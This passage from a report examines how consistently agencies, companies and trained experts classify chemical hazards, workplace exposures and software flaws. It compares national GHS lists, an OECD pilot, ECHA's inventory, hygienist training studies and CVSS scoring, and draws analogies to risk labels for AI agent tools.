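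The 240 substances also exclude those that only one side classified as carcinogens. Japan classified 60 substances as carcinogens that the EU had listed only for other hazards, and the reverse was true of 75. Including these brings the total to 375, and the two sides chose the same carcinogen category for 36% of them. That figure may understate agreement, since a missing cancer category might just mean that an agency hadn't assessed the substance for cancer yet. The 57% figure overstates how much the EU and Japan agree on what causes cancer, because it counts only substances that both classified as carcinogens.

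Susa-Anderson suggests that national guidance may explain some of the differences. The EU's guidance defines Categories 1B and 2 in the same words as the United Nations text. Japan's guidance for companies, as Yazid and colleagues describe it, also links the GHS categories to IARC's groups. Group 1 ("carcinogenic to humans") corresponds to Category 1A, Group 2A ("probably") to 1B and Group 2B ("possibly") to 2. A rule from the Washington State Legislature uses the same conversion.

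The conversion is convenient, but the IARC and GHS definitions don't match exactly. IARC can put a substance in Group 2B when there is sufficient evidence of cancer in animals and little evidence in people. Under the GHS definition, sufficient evidence in animals points to Category 1B. A classifier who read the animal studies would choose 1B, while one who converted IARC's verdict would choose 2. This would produce the most common disagreement in the table, where the EU chose 1B and Japan chose 2. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the reverse happened in 30 cases.

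### What changes when experts take a second look

Lists seldom show why an agency chose a category. *Expert Review for GHS Classification of Chemicals on Health Effects* (Morita and Morikawa, 2011) describes Japanese cases in which a reviewing expert changed the first classifier's result. Morita and Morikawa, who helped review classifications for the Japanese government and the OECD, think countries disagree mainly because classifiers use different sources of information. Differences in expertise also contribute, as does each country's freedom to leave out some GHS categories.

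Classifiers can interpret the criteria the same way and still reach different results because they rely on different studies. The first classifier of antimony trioxide put it in Category 2B for eye irritation because it had mildly irritated rabbits' eyes, but missed a newer study, done to formal laboratory standards, in which it caused no irritation. A reviewer knew of that study, and the result became "not classified". The change was larger for hydroquinone, a chemical used in photographic developing. The first classifier put it in Category 1B for reproductive toxicity because studies from 1955 to 1964 reported lost pregnancies in animals. Newer tests in rats and rabbits, which followed modern guidelines, found no such effect, so the reviewer removed the classification.

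Experts disagreed about how to interpret the data on styrene, which is used to make plastics. Its original Category 2 classification for cancer came from IARC's Group 2B, through the conversion described above. A reviewer argued that the cancers in exposed workers were probably due to butadiene, to which they had also been exposed, and that styrene caused lung tumours in mice by a mechanism specific to mice. The experts settled on "not classified" only after much discussion, and a different panel could easily have kept Category 2.

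Classifiers also misread the criteria. One put ferric chloride in Category 1 for aspiration hazard because a woman who drank a solution of it developed pneumonia after inhaling her own vomit. The reviewer pointed out that this didn't fit the GHS definition of an aspiration hazard. Clearer training might have prevented that error but wouldn't have settled the dispute about styrene.

Ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of many antifreezes, shows how risk can influence a hazard classification. The first classifier chose Category 1B for reproductive toxicity because the chemical had caused skeletal malformations in the offspring of rats and mice. The reviewer noted that the doses were very high and that human metabolism differs from that of rats. Both points can be relevant to hazard, because they can affect whether the effect would occur in people at all. But the reviewer also considered risk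 by relying on an evaluation that found negligible concern "at current human exposure levels", and the classification became "not classified".

The argument from current exposure could fail if people began to encounter more ethylene glycol. Morita and Morikawa write that experts should classify by hazard, not by risk to humans, yet they present this case as a sound correction. If experienced toxicologists mix hazard and risk under a system built on the distinction, people who label AI agent tools will probably do so too.

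In every case that Morita and Morikawa describe, the review led to a weaker category or none. They selected the cases, so this doesn't show that first classifications are usually too strict. A later comparison found many errors in the opposite direction. In *Regulatory list classifications vs. classification based on reliable published data*, Wells, Schramm and Sica report that toxicologists and other specialists reclassified more than 600 listed substances using published studies. The results were often more severe than the official classifications in the EU, Japan, China, South Korea and Malaysia, and in every region the specialists found hazards missing from the lists. Wells, Schramm and Sica worked for SAP, a software company that supplies such classifications, so they had some commercial interest in finding the lists inadequate. They suspect that newer data and different readings of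 the same data both contributed to the differences, but say the causes are hard to assess because most lists don't include reasons.

### When the same test gives different answers

Even perfect classifiers would disagree if they used studies with different results. Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies*, measured how often this happens for acute oral toxicity. They collected 7,574 results for 2,441 chemicals, with at least two per chemical, and used the numerical cut-offs to assign each result a hazard category. When one study put a chemical in a given category, another study of the same chemical did so only about 60% of the time on average.

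The table adds up the probabilities they report. Category 5 here includes everything above 2,000 mg/kg.

| Category in one study | Another study is more severe | Same category | Another study is less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 53% | 47% |
| 2 | 8% | 49% | 43% |
| 3 | 7% | 62% | 31% |
| 4 | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| 5 | 25% | 75% | – |

Of the 2,441 chemicals, 969 fell into more than one category. For example, two studies of iridium tetrachloride gave LD50s of 4.67 and 1,560, which are in Categories 1 and 4. Results in the most severe categories are among the hardest to repeat, probably in part because mild chemicals greatly outnumber severe ones in the data, so stray results from mild chemicals make up a noticeable share of Categories 1 and 2.

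Karmaus and colleagues could not explain the variation by the chemicals' structure, physical properties or uses. They conclude that it probably comes from the animals or from differences in how laboratories run the test. They recommend treating any LD50 as uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. A reported LD50 of 250 would then represent a range of about 144 to 434, which includes parts of Categories 3 and 4.

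The true rate of agreement may be somewhat higher than 60%. When the same value for a chemical appeared in several databases, the researchers usually couldn't tell whether it came from one study or several, so they kept it only once. That would have removed some separate studies that agreed. They also found errors in the databases, including a range of 500–2,000 recorded as 5,002,000, and they may not have caught every one.

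Other animal tests have similar problems. *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* (Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier analyses of repeated studies. In one analysis of eye irritation tests on rabbits, a repeat gave the same result 94% of the time for chemicals that needed no classification and 73% for the most severe category, but only 16% for Category 2B (mild irritation). Antimony trioxide was in Category 2B before the newer study cleared it, so the change isn't surprising. In two other analyses, merging the two middle categories raised their repeatability to between 71% and 88%. Repeated cancer studies led to the same GHS category less than half the time.

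If two agencies each relied on a different rat study and applied the cut-offs without error, they would choose the same category for acute toxicity about 60% of the time. The mismatches would look like poor agreement between raters, but they would come from differences between the studies. In practice, agencies often share studies or weigh several together, so they could agree more often. The 60% also isn't directly comparable with the 54% for cancer in the four-list comparison, because the two figures concern different hazards. The four lists matched least on reproductive toxicity, but the 2026 review found no analysis of how consistently the main animal studies for that hazard give the same results when repeated, so nobody can yet estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the data.

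### What comparing lists cannot show

Each agency searches for studies, decides which to trust, interprets them and applies the criteria, and it may also borrow from another agency. A comparison of lists measures the combined result of these steps. Two lists can differ on hydroquinone because one agency missed the newer tests, or match on a hundred chemicals because one agency copied the other. The overall match rate is the right figure for an importer who needs to know whether a label will change at the border. It doesn't show whether two people who read the same file and applied the same criteria would choose the same category, because the people who made these lists read different files.

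They also worked at different times. Malaysia's list dated from 2014, and Yazid and colleagues compared it with a 2017 version of the EU list, so some of the few differences could be EU revisions that Malaysia hadn't adopted. *Chemical Management*, a guide from NITE, the Japanese institute that publishes the country's classifications, explains that the government reclassifies substances when new information appears or its guidance changes. CIRS Group's *Classification Updates for 186 Substances* reports that a single annual update in Japan revised 143 existing classifications and added 43 new ones. The lists have also grown. UNITAR puts Malaysia's at 662 chemicals and Japan's at about 3,300, so a repeat of the four-list comparison could now cover nearly three times as many chemicals.

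Comparing the lists also can't show which one is right. Agreement among most of them wouldn't prove a classification correct, especially if some of them share a source.

Susa-Anderson could explain why Japan and New Zealand classified dicyclopentadiene differently because both publish the data behind their decisions. Australia, China and the EU also differed from other countries on how flammable it is, but they gave no justification that she could check. The chemical melts at about 32°C when nearly pure and below 20°C when less pure, so it can be a solid or a liquid at room temperature. Japan and Thailand classified both forms. Disagreements in a catalogue of agent tools are similarly hard to explain if its entries don't record the version and permissions of the tool the rater examined, and whether the rater read the code or only the description.

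## What harmonization achieved for chemicals

Governments that want their chemical lists to match can harmonize the criteria for each category, the evidence classifiers consult, the resulting classification, and the label users see. The GHS has gone furthest with the criteria and the label. It leaves the choice of evidence to the classifier and the classification to each government or company.

### Before the GHS

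Countries used to classify the same chemical differently, partly because their rules differed. *A Comparison of Mandatory and Voluntary Approaches* (Ta, Mokhtar and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a chemical with an oral LD50 of 257 mg/kg, which the EU called "harmful" and India called "non-toxic". Classifiers in the EU and India could have accepted the same study, read it the same way and still disagreed, because the two systems used different cut-offs. The GHS cut-offs put such a chemical in Category 3, so its label carries a skull and crossbones, the word "Danger" and the statement "Toxic if swallowed".

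Work on common criteria began at the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1990, and a United Nations conference in 1992 made a single system an international goal. The United Nations reports that the ILO, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and the UN's experts on transporting dangerous goods led the technical work and finished it in 2001. The UN's Economic and Social Council endorsed the system in July 2003.

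### Shared criteria with optional parts

The GHS is voluntary, and countries can choose which of its hazard classes and categories, called "building blocks", to adopt. Within a class, a country should adopt at least the most severe category and can't skip one in the middle, but it can leave out the mildest. Ta and colleagues list the blocks that the EU left out, which include Category 5 for acute toxicity, Category 4 for flammable liquids and Category 3 for skin irritation. A chemical with an LD50 of 3,000 therefore has no acute toxicity category in the EU but is in Category 5 in any country that uses the full scale, even though both apply the GHS correctly.

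A good record can make this kind of mismatch harmless. NITE lists one irritation result for dibutyl phthalate, a plastic softener, as "Not classified" but notes that it would be Category 3 in the UN version. A reader can tell that Japan found a mild effect and doesn't use the category for it. Yazid and colleagues think building blocks are now a fairly minor problem, because most countries have chosen similar ones and the remaining differences are easy to allow for.

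Other differences in the criteria remain. APEC (2019) found that Asia-Pacific economies differed in whether they split Category 1 into 1A and 1B, and in whether an ingredient counts towards a mixture's classification from 0.1% or from 1%. Countries also follow different editions of the GHS. OSHA's *International Programs* shows that US workplace rules followed the third edition from 2012 and mostly moved to the seventh in 2024, after the UN had published the tenth. In 2023 the EU added hazard classes that the GHS lacks, including one for chemicals that disrupt hormones, according to the American Coatings Association.

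### Shared labels

The category a classifier chooses determines most of the label. A GHS label has six elements: the product's name, the supplier's details, a signal word, a pictogram, a hazard statement and precautionary advice. The EU requires two more, including the quantity in the package. Some of the wording is still under negotiation. The UN's *Report of the Sub-Committee of Experts on the Globally Harmonized System* (2021) records that experts couldn't agree on a combined warning for skin and eye irritation, because some wanted the clearest text for workplaces and others wanted a shorter one for consumer products.

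Labels in a common format can still list different hazards for the same chemical. Ta and colleagues compared three classifications of captafol, a fungicide. The EU listed it for cancer and skin sensitization. Japan listed those two hazards and six others, so the Japanese label needed a pictogram that the EU label did not. The World Health Organization (WHO), which gives each pesticide a single overall rating, called captafol "extremely hazardous", its highest class. The WHO had raised the rating because captafol causes cancer in rats and mice. On acute toxicity alone, captafol is in Category 5, the mildest.

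Ta and colleagues point out that the WHO gives no guidance on how far to raise a pesticide's rating for a long-term hazard, so someone classifying a pesticide that isn't on the WHO's list can't tell which class to choose. Developers rating tools face a similar problem because OpenAI lists factors to consider but doesn't weight them. The GHS avoids the problem by giving each hazard its own category.

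### Three chemicals classified together

OECD's *Report on the Pilot Project on Assessing the Potential Development* (2016) describes an attempt to agree on the classifications themselves. For each of three chemicals, a sponsor gathered public data and drafted a classification for every hazard class. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) sponsored dimethyltin dichloride, Russia sponsored dicyclopentadiene and the United States sponsored dibutyl phthalate. Other countries and industry groups then submitted 373 comments, 217 of them on dicyclopentadiene. The sponsors replied in writing, and the participants settled the remaining points in one or two teleconferences per chemical.

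They reached consensus on all three, though no country had to adopt the results. The process took 18 to 20 months, including designing the report template. Each sponsor spent an average of 38 working days and each reviewer about five. At that rate, sponsors alone would need more than 170 person-years to classify a thousand chemicals, although they would presumably get faster.

The consensus shows that experts can resolve their disagreements, but not that they would have chosen the same categories separately, because they all started from the sponsor's draft and could persuade one another. Existing national lists are better evidence of what countries choose on their own. Susa-Anderson compared the joint results with those lists, nine of which covered dicyclopentadiene.

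| Hazard of dicyclopentadiene | National lists | Joint result |
|---|---|---|
| Flammable liquid | Category 2 in Australia, China and the EU; Category 3 in five others | Category 3 |
| Flammable solid | Category 1 in Japan and Thailand | Not classified |
| Toxic if swallowed | Category 3 in New Zealand; Category 4 in Japan and six others | Category 3 |
| Skin irritation | Category 2 in all nine | Category 2 |
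| Eye irritation | Category 2, 2A or 2B in seven | Not classified |
| Reproductive toxicity | None | Category 2 |
| Short-term harm to aquatic life | Category 2 in Japan and two others | Category 1 |

Some of these differences arise because dicyclopentadiene can be solid or liquid at room temperature. Japan classified the solid as flammable because of its flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite. OECD's *Report on the Proposal for Classification and Labelling (C&L) of Dicyclopentadiene* (2016) leaves the solid unclassified, because its drafters considered the flash point insufficient and found no measurements of how fast the solid burns. They put the liquid in Category 3 and added a note on when the chemical is a liquid. The participants also considered attaching a temperature range to the classification, but decided this was impractical because every chemical would then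 need one.

For toxicity when swallowed, the pilot used New Zealand's mouse study rather than Japan's rat studies. The mouse study, from 1976, gave an LD50 of 220, which is in Category 3. A 1989 rat study, done to formal laboratory standards, gave 590, which is in Category 4. The participants generally agreed that when studies of several species conflict, and nothing shows which species is most like humans, the classifier should use the most cautious result. This rule is sensible, but the GHS doesn't require it, so seven lists could reasonably use Category 4. The pilot also chose a more severe aquatic category than Japan, which had based its category on a fish. The pilot had the same fish result but found that water fleas were more sensitive.

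The eye irritation result is a reason not to trust a majority. Seven of the nine lists classified the chemical as an eye irritant, but the pilot left it unclassified. New Zealand had relied on an anonymous source that described it as "irritating", and Japan on rabbit data described as "mild" and an older EU classification. The pilot reviewed many rabbit studies and found mostly very mild effects that disappeared within a day. It also had reports of irritation in people, but couldn't trace them to their original sources. At least one of the seven lists had partly followed another, so their classifications were not all independent.

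### A wrong cut-off

For dibutyl phthalate, the pilot apparently applied the wrong version of the rules. OECD (2016) reports LD50s from 4,800 to 10,000 mg/kg and leaves the chemical unclassified for acute oral toxicity because the "Category 4 cutoff is 2 g/kg". But the UN scale also has a Category 5, which covers LD50s from 2,000 to 5,000 mg/kg. New Zealand had placed the chemical in Category 5 based on the lowest of the reported results, a mouse LD50 of 4,840 mg/kg. According to Susa-Anderson, the United States, which sponsored the chemical and doesn't use Category 5, inadvertently applied its own cut-off. The draft drew 118 comments, but the error remained in the final report.

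The practical effect is small, since Category 5 is the mildest. Most of the studies gave LD50s above 5,000 mg/kg, so a classifier who gave them more weight could reasonably have left the chemical unclassified. But the participants favoured using the most cautious result for dicyclopentadiene, and that rule points to Category 5 or worse here. In one rat study, six of ten animals died at 200 mg/kg, which would suggest Category 3. However, the drafters found no LD50 for that study and couldn't check the reliability of any of the studies.

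The drafters also had to select a limited number of sources to read, because a search for dibutyl phthalate returned 2,540 results in one database and 729 in another. The animal tests they reviewed showed no skin sensitization, so they didn't classify the chemical as a skin sensitizer. NITE had similar animal results but also relied on human case reports, and classified it as a Category 1 sensitizer. For reproductive toxicity, one South Korean ministry put dibutyl phthalate in Category 1 and another put it in Category 2.

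Dimethyltin dichloride needed the fewest comments, but the participants still disagreed over whether the evidence of harm to unborn young justified Category 2 or 1B. They settled on Category 2, and the OECD report acknowledges that such cases can lead to different classifications. They also debated whether the label should warn of damage to the thymus, where the effect was clearest, or to the "immune system", which the public would understand more easily.

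Susa-Anderson recommended that future classifiers start from a standard minimum set of sources. Differences between their results would then reflect additional information or judgement, and not just which sources they had read.

### What became of the global list

The GHS sub-committee wanted the pilot's results to help it decide whether to create a global list of classified chemicals. UNITAR had raised the idea in 2008, after finding that four existing lists classified toluene differently. In a survey that the UN (2010) summarised, government and industry experts generally supported a non-binding list. They thought it would help small countries and businesses that lack their own specialists.

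The sub-committee also compared the opinions of an ECHA committee with Japan's list. *Developments in the GHS Global List Project* (Baird, 2017) reports that 89 chemicals appeared in both and that none had identical classifications. This probably overstates the disagreement, because a difference in any one hazard class would prevent a match. Some of the opinions also seem to have covered only certain classes, since the sub-committee next asked ECHA to identify the opinions that covered every class.

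Many members wanted to start work on a list in July 2017, but a few, mainly the European Commission, were cautious, and the sub-committee didn't reach consensus. The Commission was wary of a global process running alongside the EU's own. Others worried that even a non-binding list could affect legal obligations. Baird notes that one of the pilot's three classifications could have changed the packaging rules for transporting the chemical.

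The proposal then stalled. In December 2021 Canada and the United States were still analysing a survey about it, and the agenda item was called "possible development" of a list. The same item was on the UN agenda for December 2023, with no document submitted. ECOSOC (2025) does not include a global list among the parent committee's achievements in 2023 and 2024. There was no sign by 2026 that the sub-committee had adopted one.

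### The EU's binding list

For some chemicals, the EU removes disagreement by deciding the classification itself. Suppliers must use that classification, which the EU calls "harmonized". National Law Review's *ECHA's Redesigned C&L Inventory Is Available in ECHA CHEM* (2025) reports more than 4,400 harmonized classifications. ECHA's inventory covers about 350,000 substances, so roughly one in 80 has a binding classification.

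The list grows slowly. Landbell Group's *What's happening?* (2024) describes one update that added 27 substances and revised 16, and became mandatory only in May 2026. A binding list also applies only within its jurisdiction. Great Britain has kept its own list since leaving the EU, and CDX's *UK proposes mandatory classification and labelling for 20 hazardous chemical substances* (2026) reports a proposal to add or revise 20 entries. Each entry requires a published opinion from the regulator and a decision by a government minister.

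Suppliers who follow a binding list will agree with each other even if an entry is wrong. In 2017, the EU's list put the liquid dicyclopentadiene in Category 2, but every flash point the pilot collected was between 23°C and 41°C, which is within the range for Category 3.

### Seven million company classifications

Companies classify everything else themselves, applying the official criteria to their own chemicals in what is called self-classification. HSA's *The Classification and Labelling Inventory* explains that under EU law, a company that makes or imports a hazardous substance must send ECHA its classification within a month of putting the substance on the market, whatever the quantity. ECHA now holds about seven million self-classifications, an average of 20 per substance.

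*Classification and Labelling Inventory* (Atlason, ECHA, 2013) reported that about 25% of substances had differing classifications. The inventory then held 5.8 million notifications for 122,000 substances. Some differences were legitimate, because two companies can sell the same substance with different impurities or in different physical forms. Others arose because companies had different data or disagreed about the data they shared. Errors, such as a missing label element or the wrong hazard statement, were also common.

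The 25% figure is hard to compare with the match rates between national lists. A substance counts as differing even if only one company in a hundred dissents, which makes agreement look worse than it is. But a substance with only one notifier can't show disagreement, and companies that copy a classification from a supplier or competitor will match without having assessed anything. A better measure would be how often two companies that independently classified the same substance chose the same category.

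EU law requires companies that disagree on a substance's classification to "make every effort to come to an agreed entry". In January 2013, ECHA opened an anonymous online discussion room for each substance and expected classifications to converge over time. It is unclear whether they have, because ECHA doesn't appear to have published a newer figure for disagreement. The inventory's 2025 redesign makes it easier to find the classification "with the highest agreement". That should increase convergence, but partly by encouraging companies to copy the most common classification, which might be wrong.

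Since 1 July 2026, EU rules have required the inventory to name the company behind each classification, unless the company can justify keeping its name confidential. A customer or regulator can now ask a company why it chose a milder category than its competitors. A company that classifies a substance for only some hazards must also say whether, for the others, it had no data, the data were inconclusive, or the data showed that no classification was needed. National lists often don't make clear which of these reasons applies.

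### The missing comparison

About 15 years after governments adopted the GHS, the four lists compared earlier matched on 37% to 66% of chemicals, depending on the hazard, so sharing criteria clearly didn't make classifications uniform. But we can't tell from those figures how much the GHS helped, because there is no equivalent figure from before 2003. Agreement might have risen from 20% or hardly changed. Countries that adopt the same cut-offs can no longer disagree as the EU and India did over an LD50 of 257, but nobody seems to have counted how many disagreements came from different cut-offs.

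Researchers could still estimate this by giving several classifiers the same files on a sample of chemicals and asking some to apply the old national rules and others the GHS. Comparing old and new lists would be less informative, because the evidence on many chemicals has changed since 2003 and some countries have copied classifications from others. If companies adopt a common rubric for agent tools without first recording how often their labels match, they will also lack a baseline for measuring whether the rubric improved agreement.

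## Experiments with trained raters of workplace exposure and software flaws

Two official chemical lists may disagree because the agencies judged the evidence differently or because they read different studies. To hold the evidence constant, researchers have given the same cases to several industrial hygienists, who assess workers' exposure to dust, fumes and chemicals, or to several analysts who score security flaws in software. Some of the hygienist experiments also measured how people rated before they had any training or rules, a kind of baseline the GHS lacks.

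### How hygienists rate exposure

An industrial hygienist looks at a task, such as cleaning a printing press with solvent, and compares the worker's exposure with a legal or recommended limit. Exposure varies from day to day, so hygienists who follow the American Industrial Hygiene Association's method use the 95th percentile, the level that exposure stays below 95% of the time. They then choose one of four categories:

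| Category | Name | 95th percentile of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly controlled | Below 10% of the limit |
| 2 | Well controlled | 10% to 50% of the limit |
| 3 | Controlled | 50% to 100% of the limit |
| 4 | Poorly controlled | Above the limit |

Experiments on workplace exposure can measure raters' accuracy as well as their agreement, because researchers can check the answers by sampling the air that workers breathe. Someone who guesses at random will be right 25% of the time.

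Hygienists usually have no such samples when they choose a category. Vadali, Ramachandran and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Training on Exposure Judgment Accuracy of Industrial Hygienists*, cite an anecdotal estimate that more than 90% of ratings may be based on professional judgement alone. Lowry, Fritschi and colleagues (2022), in *Use of expert elicitation in the field of occupational hygiene*, summarise earlier research in which hygienists were right about 30% of the time without monitoring data, barely better than guessing, and less than 50% of the time with it. They also tended to underestimate exposure, which can leave workers without protection.

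Raters can also overestimate exposure. Lowry and colleagues asked four certified hygienists, each with at least 15 years in mining, to estimate dust exposure for four jobs at Australian iron ore mines. All four put the most common exposure above the measured value for every job and every type of dust.

### Training in simple rules

Vadali and colleagues tested whether a little statistical training would help. They recruited 49 hygienists from six companies to rate a total of 22 tasks. Each hygienist rated only tasks at their own company. The hygienists could read about the chemicals, ventilation and protective equipment, and the researchers encouraged them to visit the workplace. The hygienists first rated each task without measurements. The researchers then revealed the measurements one at a time, and the hygienists could revise their rating after each one. Each task had between 5 and 24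 measurements, and the correct answer was the category that best fitted all of them.

The training covered the skewed shape of exposure data. Most exposures are low and a few are very high, so a hygienist who pictures a symmetrical bell curve will underestimate the 95th percentile. Suppose the limit is 100 and four measurements are 10, 20, 40 and 80. A bell curve fitted to these measurements puts the 95th percentile at about 88, which is in Category 3. A lognormal curve, which is skewed and usually fits exposure data better, puts it at about 123, which is in Category 4, even though no measurement exceeded the limit. The hygienists learned rules of thumb for estimating the 95th percentile quickly and then rated the same tasks again. They also took a test on simulated measurements before and after the training, with different numbers each time.

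| Judgements | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tasks, no measurements | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| Real tasks with measurements, before training | 46% | 53% | 1% |
| Real tasks with measurements, after training | 69% | 29% | 1% |
| Simulated test, before training | 48% | 39% | 12% |
| Simulated test, after training | 67% | 14% | 19% |

The results for real tasks are less informative than they look, because 18 of the 22 tasks were in Category 4, the highest category, and so couldn't be rated too high. Random guesses would have been too low 67% of the time, so the 65% in the first row isn't evidence of a bias. A hygienist who answered "Category 4" every time would have been right about 82% of the tasks, more than the trained hygienists got right.

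The simulated test left more room for errors in both directions. Before training, the hygienists' answers were too low about three times as often as they were too high. Afterwards, slightly more were too high. The simulated test is also better evidence that the training worked, because the second test used new numbers. When the hygienists rated the real tasks again, they had already seen all the measurements, and there was no untrained group for comparison, so some of the rise from 46% to 69% could have come from taking a second look. An earlier experiment by Logan and colleagues using videos of tasks found a similar rise, from 43% to 63%.

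The training helped some people much more than others. Of the 49 hygienists, 33 improved and four got worse. One went from no correct answers to all correct, while another went from none to 6%. The researchers also compared hygienists who rated the same task and were given the same number of measurements. In 30 of 161 such comparisons, every hygienist was wrong both before and after training. If they all chose the same wrong category, those cases would have counted as successes in a study that measured only agreement.

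*Effect of Training, Education, Professional Experience, and Need for Cognition* (Vadali, Ramachandran and Banerjee, 2012), a companion paper on the same hygienists, reports that accuracy also depended on years of experience, professional certification and the company a hygienist worked for. The company effect is hard to interpret because a company whose hygienists did well may just have had easier tasks. One company supplied 19 hygienists and a single task, while another supplied three hygienists and six tasks.

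### A checklist with four inputs

The training helped hygienists who had measurements to interpret. *Using checklists and algorithms to improve qualitative exposure judgment accuracy* (Arnold, Stenzel and colleagues, 2016) describes a checklist meant to help hygienists without measurements. It needs four pieces of information: the exposure limit, how readily the chemical evaporates, the controls in the workplace (such as ventilation), and the controls that a chemical of that kind requires. Fixed rules then convert these into a category.

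One of the rules, the "Rule of 10", assumes that each step up in ventilation or containment cuts the highest likely concentration in the air by a factor of ten. Arnold and Ramachandran (2014), in *Judgment Day*, apply it to isopropanol, a common solvent. Air saturated with isopropanol vapour contains about 60,000 parts per million. Good general ventilation is three steps up the scale, so dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of about 60. This is 15% of the limit of 400, which puts it in Category 2. Measurements at the workplace gave the same category. The hygienist still has to decide whether the ventilation counts as "good", and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that this input is more subjective than the others.

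Thirty-nine practising hygienists and eight novices, who were master's students in the subject, took part. Everyone read two-page descriptions of real workplaces, without the measurements. The practitioners were asked to rate two workplaces using their own judgement, attend an hour of training, and then use the checklist to rate the same two and two more. The novices rated three workplaces at first and ten with the checklist, and could take the work home for a week.

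Before the training, the practitioners were right 29.5% of the time and the novices 41.7%. With the checklist, the two groups together were right on 123 of 195 judgements (63%), and the novices did as well as the practitioners. Accuracy was similar for workplaces that people had rated before and for new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from seeing a case twice. The improvement may be somewhat inflated because some participants didn't hand in all their ratings and may have held back the ones they were least sure of.

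Arnold and colleagues suggest that the novices did better at first because they had recently had lectures on skewed data, while the practitioners relied on experience with very few measurements. That is possible, but the novices made only 24 judgements before training, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. Vadali and colleagues found in the companion paper that experience does affect accuracy.

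A checklist can also cause everyone to make the same mistake. Most people who used this one rated an acetone task one category too high, probably because its rules assume a pure chemical and the workplace used a mixture. For dusts and fibres, the rules can only produce Category 1, 2 or 4, so raters who follow them correctly will misclassify any exposure that belongs in Category 3.

Agreement was modest even with the checklist. The eight novices rated the same ten workplaces, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.39. Arnold and colleagues did not report a kappa from before the training, so it's unclear whether the checklist made people more consistent with each other. They also report kappas of around 0.8 for pairs of novices, which is hard to reconcile with 0.39, since Fleiss' kappa is based on agreement between pairs. Pairs of practitioners had similarly high kappas, but some pairs had only one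 or two workplaces in common, so a single match could produce a kappa of 1.

### Agreement before and after discussion

Researchers who study disease in large populations often know only a person's job title, so they use a job-exposure matrix, a table that gives each occupation one exposure level wherever the person works. This table resembles a catalogue that gives each agent tool one risk label wherever someone installs it.

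Dobson, Demou and Semple (2021), in *Occupational Exposure to Second-Hand Tobacco Smoke*, built such a table for the UK. All three had experience measuring second-hand smoke, and they separately judged whether at least 10% of the people in each of 412 occupations were likely to be exposed to it at work. They disagreed on 111 occupations, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. After they discussed the conflicts and rated again, they disagreed on 67, and kappa rose to 0.66.

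The second figure is weaker evidence that the ratings are reliable, because the researchers judged separately in the first round but knew one another's answers and reasons in the second. Some probably changed their minds because a colleague had pointed out something they had missed, such as that plumbers work in smokers' homes. Others may have deferred to a more confident colleague. Kappa rises by the same amount either way, and it would also rise if the discussion persuaded someone to give up a correct answer. There were no measurements to show which changes were improvements.

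The first figure is a better guide to how another expert working alone would rate these occupations. The researchers could have tested whether the discussion produced better rules by writing down what they agreed and giving it to new raters working separately. If those raters also reached about 0.66, the improvement would come from the rules and not just from the three people who discussed them.

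The finished table also doesn't show the disagreements that remained after the discussion. The researchers still disagreed about all five skilled agricultural occupations, but the table lists all five as exposed because the majority voted that way.

In *Evaluation of the Suitability of an Existing Job–Exposure Matrix*, Dimakakou, Johnston and colleagues (2020) compared an existing job–exposure table with one expert's ratings. Without seeing the table's ratings, the expert rated 43 common jobs as having high, medium, low or no exposure to each of five pollutants.

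| Pollutant | Same level | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Biological dust (such as flour or wood) | 74% | 0.58 |
| Fumes | 67% | 0.52 |
| Dust of any kind | 58% | 0.44 |
| Diesel exhaust | 67% | 0.42 |
| Mineral dust | 51% | 0.22 |

The rate of exact agreement was the same for fumes and diesel, but the kappas differ because the diesel labels were spread less evenly across the categories. For every pollutant except dust of any kind, most of the matches were jobs that both sources called unexposed, such as teaching and secretarial work. The expert and the table also tended to agree on the most exposed jobs, but agreed much less on jobs with medium or low exposure. If tool labels follow the same pattern, raters will usually agree about a calculator or a tool that wipes disks, and agree less often about the many tools in between.

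Dimakakou and colleagues suggest merging the high and medium categories, and the low and unexposed categories. This would probably raise agreement, but the table would no longer distinguish a carpenter's exposure to dust from a cleaner's.

### Scoring software flaws

Security analysts who score software flaws have a task closer to rating agent tools. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard way to score a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the analyst answers eight questions, called metrics, and a formula turns the answers into a score and a band from "none" to "critical". Many companies use the result to decide which flaws to fix first. According to the official specification, the score should not depend on which analyst assigns it.

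*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested how consistently 196 current CVSS users scored software flaws. They had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average, and each scored four flaws from short written descriptions. The study focused on three metrics: Attack Vector (how an attacker reaches the system), User Interaction (whether someone other than the attacker must act) and Scope (whether the damage can spread beyond the faulty component).

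| Flaw | Metric | Approximate split |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious file opened in Google Chrome | Attack Vector | 70% network, 30% local |
| Malicious file opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | 60% local, 40% network |
| Web page that runs an attacker's code when a user follows a malicious link | User Interaction | 76% required, 24% not |
| Web page that stores an attacker's code and runs it for every visitor | User Interaction | 58% required, 42% not |
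| Each of five flaws | Scope | 60% unchanged, 40% changed |

When people split 60–40, two of them picked at random give the same answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. One participant said of Scope, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

The splits seem to come largely from unclear boundaries. Under the official guidance, the stored code does require user interaction, because the victim has to visit the page. Many participants apparently counted only a more deliberate act, such as clicking a malicious link. Both malicious files can arrive over the internet, but the guidance classes the Chrome flaw as a network attack and the Acrobat flaw as a local one, for reasons spread across several documents. The dispute described earlier over where "write" ends and "administer" begins for agent tools looks like the same kind of problem.

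Wunder and colleagues chose these metrics because experts had called them difficult, so agreement across all eight could be higher. But they left out the other five because those depended more on details missing from the descriptions, such as how a company normally installs the software.

Most participants also agreed on a wrong answer to a question about the Availability metric. Of the 196, 112 said that it covers the availability of data. According to the documentation, it covers only the performance and operation of the affected component, the answer that 74 people gave.

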